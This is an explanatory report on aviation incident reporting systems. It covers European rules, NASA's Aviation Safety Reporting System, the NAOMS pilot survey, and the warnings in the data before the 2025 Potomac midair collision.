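Pooled reports should matter more for fires during flight in parts of an aircraft that the crew cannot reach, an issue that EASA and its partners added to the portfolio in 2026. If a crew smells burning behind a panel and lands safely, there may be nothing for an accident investigator to study, but the airline still has a report. Authorities can file it under fire, smoke and pressurisation with similar reports from other airlines. None of the 15 new actions mentions fire in its title. This is to be expected, because a remedy can come well after an issue enters the portfolio, once the detailed assessment and choice of remedies follow, and older actions in the plan may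 already help.

Much of the work before this point depends on national authorities, and the Commission found in 2020 that the depth of their analysis varied. Some lacked staff, and some were unsure what the law required. Several complained that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. More reports could leave them even less, even if the increase comes from a healthier safety culture.

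The Commission also tried to find out whether the 2014 regulation had prevented accidents. It compared the actual accident rate, which fell from 3.5 to 1.3 accidents per million flights, with an estimate that assumed the rate would have stayed level from late 2015 without the regulation. However, according to the Commission's own figures, the rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, so the comparison probably overstates the regulation's effect. The Commission acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety measures, and concluded only that the regulation had likely made some contribution.

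### Combining reports with other data

EASA now wants to combine incident reports with other kinds of data, as American analysts did when they matched terrain alarms with radar tracks. Its programme for this, Data4Safety, includes national authorities, airlines, airports, air traffic management organisations and staff representatives. Florian Guillermet, who leads EASA, gives the example of comparing cybersecurity events with safety events, which could help analysts understand risks that cross from one field into the other. He does not name a hazard that the programme has found so far.

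In 2026 EASA made big data one of three new strategic priorities in the European plan. It is also reviewing how it draws up the plan. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for a fully revised version, which would apply from 2027. Better tools could help find details like the worn paint in the captain's narrative, as text mining did with the American wrong-runway reports. They would help less with the missing risk scores, because software would have to estimate what the official who handled the report did not record.

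## How NASA's voluntary reporting system works

In the hypothetical runway incursion, the captain had to file a report, which the airline passed to the regulator. At an American airport, the captain could also have sent an account to NASA, which cannot punish pilots or airlines. The FAA chose this arrangement after trying to collect such reports itself and finding that people in aviation did not trust it with them.

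### The FAA's own programme

The FAA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in spring 1975, about five months after the crash of TWA Flight 514. Under the FAA circular that introduced it, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would not discipline anyone involved in an event if one of them reported it within five days. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

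Reporters had to send their accounts to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The FAA promised anonymity only to people who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

Many people in aviation remembered an earlier FAA study of near-collisions in the air. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) reports that the people who supplied its data believed the FAA had kept the results to itself and had manipulated or left out data. Most aviation organisations therefore opposed the new programme. The pilots' union wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to an FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

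On 15 August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to take over its reporting programme. The aim, according to a chronology entry quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), was to overcome fears that the FAA's programme "would not provide genuine immunity". The FAA then asked five organisations, including unions for pilots and controllers, to recommend the new system to their members. They agreed after the FAA promised to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

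NASA began receiving reports in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) still waived discipline for everyone involved in a reported event, so the main changes were that NASA received the reports and removed the names without being asked. NASA was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, although the designers had expected 2,000. Eisenbraun describes the earlier flow of reports as light. Unions and pilots' associations were now also encouraging their members to report, so the increase may not be due only to NASA's independence.

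### Four principles

Hooey (2021), the system's director, sets out its four principles in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Reporting is *voluntary* and does not replace legally required reports. It is *confidential* because NASA removes details that would identify the people and companies involved. It is *non-punitive* because NASA does not give the FAA reports to use for discipline, and the FAA does not ask for them. It is *independent* because NASA is neither the reporter's employer nor the regulator.

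Despite this independence, the FAA pays for the system. AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006) reports that, the year before, trade groups helped prevent a funding cut that could have closed the system. The aviation community also has a say in how NASA runs it, through an advisory committee that includes the FAA and the NTSB.

### What the FAA promises

The FAA promises people who submit reports *use immunity*, which restricts what it may do with a report, and *transactional immunity*, which spares the reporter a penalty. Reynard uses these terms to distinguish the two promises in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which he wrote while directing ASRS in the 1990s.

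A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, grants use immunity. The FAA may not use a report sent to NASA under the programme, or any information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exception is information about crimes or accidents.

The second promise matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example because a controller saw it. The terms are in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty, which is a fine, or suspend the pilot's certificate, if the case meets four conditions:

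- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have broken its rules in any enforcement action in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

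If the FAA finds a pilot in violation but waives the penalty, the pilot cannot use the waiver again for five years. The pilot can still send NASA as many reports as they like, and the FAA still cannot use them.

The waiver has other limits. It does not mention revocation of a certificate, which is harsher than suspension. The circular is, by its own description, guidance without the force of law, so the waiver has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme, and unlike the EU's just culture rule, it does not bind employers.

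NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name attached. Crime reports go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accident reports go to the NTSB and the FAA. A pilot who badly damages an aircraft therefore gains no protection by reporting it to NASA, and ASRS collects mainly near misses and smaller hazards.

### The dispute over immunity

The original waiver, which covered everyone involved in an event, lasted three years. In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond announced that the agency would end it while keeping the reports confidential. Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

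Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the agency's figures. In about 28% of the halted cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, Burton found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. ASRS staff also checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries and found that only 175 concerned a reported event. In 21 of those, the waiver did not apply and the FAA could have acted anyway.

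Judging by these figures, Bond seems to have overstated the harm to enforcement. Immunity mattered directly to few reports, since only about 3% concerned possible violations. Supporters of immunity replied that people often cannot tell whether they have broken a rule, and without it might keep quiet when in doubt.

The two sides compromised. From July 1979, the waiver covered only the person who reported, excluded people with an earlier violation, and required reporters to prove they had filed on time. In return, the FAA wrote its ban on using the reports into a regulation. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the system, and that a system like ASRS could conceivably work without any waiver but not without use immunity.

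The narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Other changes have contributed to the growth, so the figures cannot show how much the waiver still matters.

### From the reporter to the database

The captain could describe missing the worn stop line in the form on NASA's website, but most reports now arrive through airlines and other partners. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, forecasts about 126,000 ASRS reports for that year, including 107,100 that partners would forward from their own reporting programmes. NASA says in the same filing that people trust the system because they report to it directly and not to an employer, but that describes only about 15% of the forecast reports. In the other cases, the reporter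 has already decided to tell the company.

Staff stamp the report with the date and check it for crimes and accidents. Two analysts then read it within five working days, put it in a broad category and decide whether it needs urgent action. Analysts have at least 10 years' experience as pilots, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that the first reading typically took a little over a day in 2012.

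If the controller has also reported the incursion, the analysts combine the two reports into one record. Linda Connell, who then directed ASRS, told Rosenkrans that people otherwise risk deciding on a cause from one side's account alone. Combining reports also stops one event from counting twice, as it can in EASA's figures.

An analyst who wants more detail, such as how faded the line was, can telephone the captain, whose name and number are on the *identification strip* at the top of the form. In 1979 analysts wanted to call reporters in about 16% of cases and reached them in about 70% of those cases.

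Reynard explains that the system's mandate forbids analysts to confirm or refute a report by contacting anyone besides the reporter, and that the system has no resources for investigations. If the captain blames the paint and the controller thinks the captain was not paying attention, the record will contain only the captain's version unless the controller also files a report. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify the reports.

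Next, the analyst removes names, companies, aircraft registrations and anything else that might reveal who was involved. This takes judgement, because a rare type of aircraft at a small airport could also identify a pilot. Hooey says analysts decide what to remove case by case and need operational experience to keep the details that matter for safety.

NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the captain as proof of filing within the 10 days. It keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

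The drawback of this protection is that NASA cannot call the captain with another question if ten similar reports arrive the following year, because it no longer knows who the captain was.

If the analysts have chosen the report for full processing, they code it using ASRS's own taxonomy. They pick values from fixed lists for details such as the location and weather, and write a one- or two-sentence summary to go with the captain's narrative. They also code what went wrong as one or more *anomalies*. The incursion might count as both a ground conflict and a failure to follow a clearance. In Reynard's time, analysts also coded the factors that had kept an incident from becoming an accident, much as European officials now do with safety barriers. A final reviewer checks the coding before the record goes into the public database.

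### The reports that the public never sees

ASRS keeps a brief record of every report that lists its broad categories but omits the narrative. Rosenkrans counts 219,092 of these records for 2008 to 2011. Analysts chose only about 13% of the reports, or roughly 28,000, for the public database. The FAA's *Business Rules*, a guide to the data, puts the share at less than 20%.

Analysts use their own judgement to choose which reports to process fully, but in 2021 they were fully processing every report about drones or hazardous materials because the FAA had asked for special studies. The public database therefore reflects what NASA was studying as well as what people reported.

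The budget probably explains much of this selection. NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process ASRS reports, of which $2.84 million is for labour. That is about $24 for each of the 126,000 reports. At the $60 an hour that NASA assumes for an airline pilot's time, $24 pays for 24 minutes, which has to cover two readings and any telephone call, coding and alert. The $24 excludes the work of NASA's own staff.

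Anyone can search the public database without giving a reason, and users have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006. NASA can be more open than the European authorities because its records no longer name the companies involved.

### Who reports

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. February 2026, a short month, brought fewer than the usual 10,000.

| Reporters, February 2026 | Reports | Share |
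|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| General aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
| Military and other | 672 | 8% |
| Controllers | 266 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |
| Total | 8,846 | 100% |

Pilots sent more than two thirds of the reports and controllers only 3%. This is a weakness because a misunderstood clearance like the one at Dulles involves both pilots and controllers. Connell writes in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* that controllers have historically filed few reports because they come under different disciplinary rules and so gain less from the waiver.

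Controllers' share of intake can change quickly. It rose from about 1% to about 10% after the FAA set up a separate confidential programme for them and began copying that programme's reports to NASA in late 2009. Only 56 controllers wrote to NASA directly in 2011, compared with 1,689 in 2006. Controllers had plenty to report, but they preferred a programme designed for them. The February figure of 3% is well below the 10% peak, and a change in what the FAA forwards could explain the drop as easily as a change in controllers' willingness to report.

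### Alerts, searches and studies

If an analyst thinks a reported problem, such as a worn stop line, is a continuing hazard, NASA can send the airport an *alert message* before the report is fully coded. It issues alert bulletins for urgent problems and "For Your Information" notices for lesser ones. NASA also discusses selected cases with the FAA in a monthly conference call. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, analysts issued a bulletin only if the report was credible, the danger did not come from someone's negligence, and a remedy was technically feasible.

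NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Of the 36 it sent in February 2026, 13 concerned airports, eight concerned air traffic control and five concerned aircraft or their equipment. Alerts used to be much more common relative to reports. In its first quarter, ASRS sent 130 alerts from 1,464 reports and received replies to 108, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The rate may have fallen partly because early reporters described hazards that had built up for years, while airlines now forward large numbers of routine reports.

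The newsletter, CALLBACK, has appeared every month since 1979. It prints extracts from reports, with comments, so that other crews can learn from them, and is read about 1.5 million times a year. Sharing reports this way is the simplest remedy for what happened in 1974, when only United's pilots received the warning about the Dulles approach.

Government agencies can ask for a *quick response*, an analysis of the reports on an urgent subject. It usually takes two to ten working days. By the end of 2023, NASA had completed 145 of these, on subjects such as flights with similar call signs, and had published 64 longer studies. One of the longer studies, on aircraft that fly into the turbulence behind another aircraft, has been running since 2007. Analysts use extra questions to collect details such as the spacing between the two aircraft. During the pandemic, staff processed 2,270 reports related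 to COVID-19 and sent the FAA 56 weekly updates.

ASRS has "no direct operational authority of its own", according to NASA's *Program Outputs*. If an airport ignores an alert about its stop line, NASA can raise the issue with the FAA but cannot order the airport to repaint it.

### Changes that followed, and changes that NASA claims

Hooey describes a report complaining that the LED lights set into a runway were so bright that they harmed pilots' night vision just before touchdown. NASA alerted the airport, whose staff tested several brightness settings with air traffic control and asked pilots for their opinions after landing. The airport then made a lower setting its default.

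In another case, an arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000, so a crew that trusted it could have flown 1,000 feet too low. This crew noticed the error and reprogrammed their flight computer during the descent. After the alert, the publisher admitted missing that altitude in an earlier revision, issued a notice and promised corrected charts within two weeks.

Both hazards were plain from one report, so no analyst had to find a pattern. The system gave reporters a safe way to speak up and a way to reach an organisation outside their company that could fix the problem.

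A third case depended more on the number of incidents. A pilot reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated after light turbulence at 40,000 feet. The aircraft had been fitted with winglets (upturned wingtips) after it left the factory. When the FAA looked into the alert, it found about 40 similar incidents, which showed that the problem was not confined to one aircraft. It then began a formal safety review to consider a remedy. Hooey does not say what the review decided.

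NASA chose these examples, but the replies from the airport, the publisher and the FAA make them fairly good evidence. A weaker example is an alert about taxi instructions at Charlotte. NASA's briefing lists it as a success, although the airport already knew about the problem, according to the reply.

NASA's larger claims have less support. In its anniversary account, NASA calls ASRS "key" to the development of crew resource management, which is training in how crews communicate and share decisions. It also says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight, and played a part in the origins of airliners' collision-avoidance system. These claims are plausible, because ASRS collected thousands of accounts of human error when few other sources existed. But the account does not identify which reports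 or studies mattered, or show what the FAA would have done without them. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Bond took the opposite view in 1979, telling Congress that the FAA already knew about most of the problems that ASRS identified. He was trying to end the waiver at the time and had a reason to play down the system's value, just as pilots who benefited from the waiver had a reason to praise it. But even if Bond was right, the reports could still help get known problems fixed. Reynard describes people asking ASRS for data to support a safety improvement that was close to acceptance and needed "a little extra push". The FAA had known for years about the misunderstanding that led to the crash of Flight 514, and a file of similar reports from several airlines would have made it harder to ignore.

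## What studies of the report data can and cannot show

One pilot's report about oscillating wings led the FAA to about 40 similar incidents. The report was enough to identify the hazard, but not to establish how common it was. Choosing between safety problems also requires knowing how often each one occurs and whether it is becoming more frequent. Researchers have tried to estimate this from the reports themselves, from surveys of crews and, in Europe, by comparing the number of reports with a forecast.

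### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of public ASRS records about a hazard depends on how many flights there are, how often the hazard arises per flight, how likely people are to report it, and how likely NASA's analysts are to select the report for the public database. Only the hazard's frequency per flight measures risk. Changes in the other three factors can hide a change in risk or even move the number of records in the opposite direction, as in this invented example about crews who miss a stop line.

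| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | +10% |
| Missed lines per 1,000 flights | 2.0 | 1.5 | −25% |
| Missed lines | 2,000 | 1,650 | −17.5% |
| Share that crews report | 20% | 40% | Doubled |
| Reports | 400 | 660 | +65% |
| Reports per 1,000 flights | 0.4 | 0.6 | +50% |
| Share that analysts select | 20% | 15% | −25% |
| Public records | 80 | 99 | +24% |

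Taxiing has become safer because crews miss the line a quarter less often. But reports have risen by 65%, perhaps because airlines introduced an easier form. The usual correction, dividing by the number of flights, removes only the effect of the extra traffic, and reports per flight still rise by half. To find the true rate, a researcher would have to know what share of events crews report. That share can't be calculated from the reports alone, because they don't include unreported events.

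Willingness to report can change quickly. After the 2006 crash at Lexington, ASRS received a burst of reports about aircraft using the wrong runway. Its director cited this as an example of how volatile reporting is, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The crash gave pilots and controllers a reason to notice and report the problem, though runways had presumably not become more confusing.

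Report counts can also rise because activity rises. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counted more occurrences involving firefighting aircraft between July 2019 and March 2020 than in any full financial year since 2000. But that bushfire season also had around four times as much aerial firefighting as other recent seasons. The ATSB's *A safety analysis of aerial firefighting occurrences in Australia* concludes that the risk per flight had probably not risen significantly. The bureau relied more on judgement than calculation for this conclusion, because it did not have activity figures for the whole 20 years.

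A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a voluntary programme for American charter operators, and its monthly reports dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. According to AIN's *ACSF*, the foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic might explain the high January figure, or that safety might have improved, but cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part. A manager who saw only the 30% drop could mistake lower participation for better safety.

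Comparisons between hazards have the same weakness. Deviations from the assigned altitude, course or speed made up 25% of the foundation's reports, and engine problems less than 1%. The foundation takes this as a sign that human error dominates. That may well be right, but pilots also have more reason to report deviations, because they may have broken a rule and reporting it gives them protection. They gain less by reporting a rough engine, and the mechanics will record the fault anyway.

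Analysts' selection of reports further distorts the public ASRS database. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, notes that the database includes every report that analysts code as a near mid-air collision, a loss of control, a critical equipment problem, a severe conflict on the ground or controlled flight towards terrain. Analysts choose only some of the rest. Near mid-air collisions therefore make up a considerably larger share of the public records than of the reports NASA received.

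### Sorting the narratives by computer

Software can read far more narratives than a person can, and the public database is well suited to testing it because an expert has assigned codes to each narrative. A researcher can have a language model code the narratives without seeing the expert's codes, then count how often the model and the expert agree. Enough people now process the data automatically that NASA asked them in May 2026 how they use its files, before it changes the database's structure.

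High accuracy in such a test means only that the model agrees with the analyst. It cannot show whether the event happened as the reporter described it, because NASA does not verify the reports and the model has only their text. A model also cannot correct for reports that crews never wrote or narratives that analysts left out of the database.

A good classifier can help researchers find reports of a rare hazard but still give a misleading count of them. Suppose a researcher downloads 10,000 records, the most that NASA allows at once, and 10 of them describe one kind of confusion over stop lines. The classifier recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other records. It will find nine of the ten, along with about 100 false alarms. An analyst can read those 109 narratives in a day or two, instead of reading all 10,000. But a researcher who took 109 as the number of cases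 would overstate it about elevenfold, even though the classifier had sorted 99% of the records correctly. If the researcher switched the following year to a classifier that produced half as many false alarms, the hazard would appear to have almost halved.

### NASA's survey of airline pilots

NASA knew that ASRS data could not show how often incidents occur. In 2008, the NASA Office of Inspector General described ASRS as unsuitable for statistical comparisons of changes in safety and explained that managers had designed a second project, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), to complement it. NASA began NAOMS in 1997, after a White House commission called for the rate of fatal air accidents to fall by 80 percent within ten years.

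NASA would have interviewers telephone a random sample of pilots instead of waiting for reports. They would ask how many hours and flights each pilot had flown in a recent period, and how many times each event on a long list had happened, from bird strikes to engine failures. The answers would give both the number of events and the amount of flying, so analysts could calculate a rate. The survey would also count pilots who had seen none of these events, who do not appear in ASRS.

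The main difficulty was deciding how far back pilots could remember accurately. According to GAO, the project's survey specialist asked five pilots to list every take-off and landing of the past four weeks from memory, then again at home using their logbooks. Based on the results, the specialist recommended asking only about the past week. But few pilots have an engine failure in any given week, so a one-week period would have required a much larger sample. The team tried periods from one week to six months in a trial with 600 pilots but did not settle on one. It chose 60 days only after the full survey had begun.

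The trial did show that pilots were more likely to respond, and answered more completely, by telephone than by post. Postal questionnaires cost $67 each, and 70% of pilots returned them but left almost 5% of the questions blank. Telephone interviews cost $85 each, and 81% of pilots took part and answered every question.

Interviewing ran from spring 2001 to the end of 2004. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives a total of 29,882 pilots. Of these, 25,105 answered the airline survey and the rest took a shorter one for general aviation. That is about 6,700 airline interviews a year, fewer than the 8,000 to 9,000 the team thought it needed to detect changes in rates. NASA had also planned to survey controllers, mechanics and flight attendants, but never did.

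### The dispute over the results

NASA published no analysis of the survey answers. It invited groups of aviation experts to assess whether the figures were valid, but never gave them the raw data and disbanded the groups before they reached agreement. The FAA, which NASA had expected to be a main user, thought some questions were irrelevant, too subjective or already covered by other systems. In January 2007 NASA handed an online version of the survey to the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, which did not fully adopt it.

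The Associated Press asked for the results under the Freedom of Information Act. Without that request, they would probably have "rested in benign neglect", according to AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009). NASA refused, and in October 2007 the Associated Press reported that NASA was withholding the results. According to SpaceNews, they showed that runway incursions, bird strikes and near-collisions in the air were more common than the government's other sources suggested.

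At a House of Representatives committee hearing the same month, NASA's head, Michael Griffin, said the agency had been wrong to close the project without fully analysing the data and publishing a final report, but denied that it had tried to hide the results. He said NASA had cancelled the survey after a 2004 review raised doubts about its reliability. GAO's history of the project suggests there was also a more routine reason, because NASA had always planned to stop paying for the survey in 2004 and pass it to another organisation.

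NASA released an edited version of the data in December 2007. When a reporter at a press conference about the release asked Griffin how the figures could help anyone judge aviation safety, he replied, "Well, I don't know. That would be up for you to determine" (transcript quoted by Nolan Law Group, 2020).

### What the reviewers found

The survey's higher counts might mean that the official systems missed many events, which would be unsurprising because some of those systems rely on voluntary reports. But the survey also had faults that could have inflated its counts, and two reviews in 2009 examined these faults.

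GAO concluded that the project had shown such a survey was feasible and that the team had followed accepted design principles. Its main concern was the sample, which had too many captains, experienced pilots and crews of large long-haul aircraft. To stay independent of the FAA, the team drew the sample from a public list of licence holders, which pilots could opt out of. The list did not show who worked for an airline, so the team kept only pilots with certain qualifications, including a flight engineer's certificate, which dates from the era of three-person cockpits. This left about 36,000 names to represent roughly 100,000 airline pilots.

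GAO also warned that several people can witness the same event. If an analyst scales up from the sample to all pilots, a bird strike on an aircraft with two pilots counts twice, and a near-collision between two such aircraft counts four times. Calculating a rate per hour flown corrects for having two pilots on each aircraft, because both pilots' hours count too, but a near-collision is still counted once for each aircraft. The survey could therefore show twice as many near-collisions as a system that counts each one once, even if neither missed any.

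The National Research Council was more critical. It found that many of the pilots who reported any events gave implausibly high numbers, both for those events and for the hours and flights they had flown. Pilots also often rounded their answers. The interviewers' software could have queried unlikely figures, and the reviewers thought that asking pilots to check their logbooks would have helped. Some questions were about things a pilot could hardly have known without a post-flight inspection, such as where smoke had come from.

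To protect confidentiality, interviewers did not ask for the date of an event or the aircraft involved, so nobody could work out whether small airliners had more trouble than large ones. Before releasing the data, NASA also put flying hours into broad bands and grouped the answers by year, which made it impossible to look for seasonal patterns or see what happened in the months after a change in procedure.

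The council recommended against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. Its reviewers had seen only the edited data, and they accepted that many of the biases would matter less for trends if those biases stayed constant from year to year. They also considered surveys a sound way to measure such events in principle. The episode therefore does not settle whether the official systems were undercounting. A random sample can remove the bias that arises when people choose whether to report, but only if it represents the right people and they remember accurately.

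### The Australian firefighting survey

A survey can also supply the figure missing from the invented example by asking people whether they reported what happened to them. The ATSB surveyed aerial firefighting pilots in this way. According to Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026), 91 of the 149 pilots who answered (61%) had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, but only 52 (35% of all respondents) had reported one.

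If all 52 were among the 91, then 57% of the pilots who experienced an incident reported at least one, and 39 pilots reported none. The survey figures count pilots rather than incidents, so the share of incidents that reached the authorities could differ from 57%. For example, if each of the 91 had three incidents and the 52 reported one each, the authorities would have heard about 52 of 273 incidents, or 19%.

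The survey period includes the busy 2019–20 season. Even if the ATSB had known exactly how many hours the aircraft flew that year, its rate of occurrences per flight hour would probably have been too low. The trend could still be right if pilots had reported the same share of incidents each year, but the survey figures combine all six years and cannot show whether they did.

The pilots' answers suggest one reason for the gap. They were most critical of the response to incidents reported to the agency that had dispatched the aircraft, according to Australian Flying's *Reporting culture concerns in aerial firefighting pilot survey* (2026). People who expect nothing to happen have little reason to file a report. But the survey was small and covered one unusual branch of flying, and pilots who were unhappy with the system may have been more likely to answer, so their reporting rate is not a reliable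 guide to reporting at airlines. Since the survey, the New South Wales Rural Fire Service has introduced a safety management system for its aviation work.

### The Commission's review of the European rules

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) uses a method called *interrupted time series* to examine what the regulation changed. The contractor used data from 2009 to 2015, along with other variables such as air traffic, to forecast what would have happened up to 2019 without the regulation, then compared the forecast with what did happen.

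Reporting rose faster than forecast in every part of aviation that the rules cover. The Central Repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. The forecast allowed for growing traffic, so extra flights alone do not explain the rise. The regulation is a likely cause, but the method assumes that nothing else changed the trend. Many companies were already building up their reporting under other safety rules, and the comparison includes no similar companies to which the regulation did not apply.

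According to the European Commission, the repository held 2,548,578 reports at the end of 2019, so the figure of 2.3 million on the ECCAIRS website must be out of date or incomplete. Adding the records from 2023 and 2024 brings the total to more than 3.2 million, even without those from 2020 to 2022.

Reports also became about 10% more complete, which the contractor measured by how often the compulsory fields contained an entry. This measure counts wrong entries as well as right ones, so it does not show whether the data became more accurate.

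The Commission could not establish whether people were reporting everything they should. In its survey, 45 of 71 respondents believed that the authorities collected reports of all dangerous occurrences. National authorities, the largest group of respondents, took a more favourable view than industry representatives, who said that some events went unreported. The Commission could not resolve the question from the databases, partly because many authorities store mandatory and voluntary reports together. An analyst therefore cannot easily tell whether a rise in reports comes from better compliance with the law or from more voluntary reporting.

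The evaluation found no apparent improvement in the analysis and follow-up of reports, and attributed this more to a shortage of staff and money than to the rules. At an industry workshop, 23 of 25 representatives said it was unclear what authorities did with the reports they received. Fewer than half had taken preventive or corrective action as a result of their own analysis, although almost all had used it for other purposes, such as training.

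Legal protection for reporters was also patchy. The Commission found that 11 countries had not named a body to enforce the just culture rules, and only four of 31 people at the industry workshop knew whether their country had one. Even with such a body, colleagues at small companies could often work out from the circumstances who an anonymous report was about.

The evaluation states that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" about whether the regulation reduced accidents, but also that it has likely helped safety. The first statement fits the evidence better, since the accident rate was already falling before the rules applied. The rate of serious incidents is also a poor guide to the regulation's effect, because it peaked in 2016, the first full year of the new rules, and the Commission attributes the peak to changes in how officials classified events.

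The Commission nevertheless estimated that the regulation brought benefits worth €66.48 million between 2015 and 2019, or €1.14 for every euro of cost. If the true costs were 14% higher, there would be no net benefit. An error of that size is quite possible, because few companies returned the questionnaire about their costs.

### Finding a hazard and measuring it

The American, Australian and European evidence all shows that reports are good for identifying kinds of hazard but poor for measuring how common they are. In 2011, controllers' reports led ASRS to issue 23 alerts. One was about two arrival routes that used the same name for a waypoint, and another was about minimum altitudes missing from radar displays, a problem much like the one at Dulles in 1974. These problems could be corrected without knowing how often they confused people. ASRS staff also told Rosenkrans that controllers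 were finding faults in new air traffic software early, "almost like a quality assurance department".

Rates matter when an authority has to choose between hazards or find out whether a remedy has worked. The NAOMS team came to play down calculating rates from the survey alone. It wanted to use the survey to identify trends worth examining more closely in other data, such as flight recordings and radar tracks. At the time, those sources covered only some airlines or parts of the airspace and did not show what a pilot had been thinking, but radar records two aircraft passing too close together whether or not anybody reports it.

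## The 2025 Reagan National collision and the warnings already in the data

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It was the country's deadliest air accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Radar had already recorded thousands of close passes between airliners and helicopters near the airport, and crews and controllers had reported some of them. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), sets out which databases contained warnings, who could see them and what was done about them.

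### A helicopter route below a landing path

The jet, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, was circling to land on runway 33, which was used for only about 7% of arrivals when aircraft were landing towards the north. The helicopter was following Route 4 down the east bank of the river, where the chart gave a maximum altitude of 200 feet. At that height over the bank, a helicopter would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and closer if it flew further out over the water. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart, but several Army pilots told investigators they thought it kept them apart.

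The helicopter was at about 300 feet when it hit the jet, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB found that the helicopter crew's instruments probably showed an altitude about 100 feet too low. The crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, a practice called *visual separation*, but they had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because its designers had blocked such instructions below 900 feet during descent to limit nuisance alarms.

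### What the databases held

| Source | Period | Records near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 reports of close calls with helicopters | Anyone |
| FAA near-collision database | 1987–March 2021 | 30 reports, at least some involving helicopters | Anyone, though the FAA stopped updating it in 2021 |
| Airline crews' voluntary reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | Each airline for its own reports; ASIAS |
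| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 reports of close calls with helicopters | FAA air traffic staff; ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls with helicopters | FAA air traffic staff; ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | None | The Army |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 2021–2024 | 5,328 traffic warnings and 78 instructions to climb or descend, all caused by helicopters | Each airline for its own flights; ASIAS |
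| Automated screening of radar data | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 close passes with helicopters | FAA air traffic staff; ASIAS |
| Radar flight tracks | January 2018–February 2025 | 348 passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | FAA air traffic staff |

Several of the written reports described problems that investigators later found in the accident. One airline pilot landing on runway 33 told ASRS that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the airliner, then seemed to turn straight into its path. In April 2024 another pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned, and asked for better separation between airplanes and helicopters. These accounts were public, but NASA can only alert others to a hazard, not make them fix it.

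Some of the reports probably describe the same event, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. The NTSB concluded that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year. Many others probably went unreported. A quality specialist who had worked at the tower until 2022 told investigators that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because it made the facility "look bad". Controllers, though, said they were comfortable using their voluntary programme. The Army's count of zero is little evidence of safe flying, because the brigade's pilots had not filed any hazard reports in the previous year.

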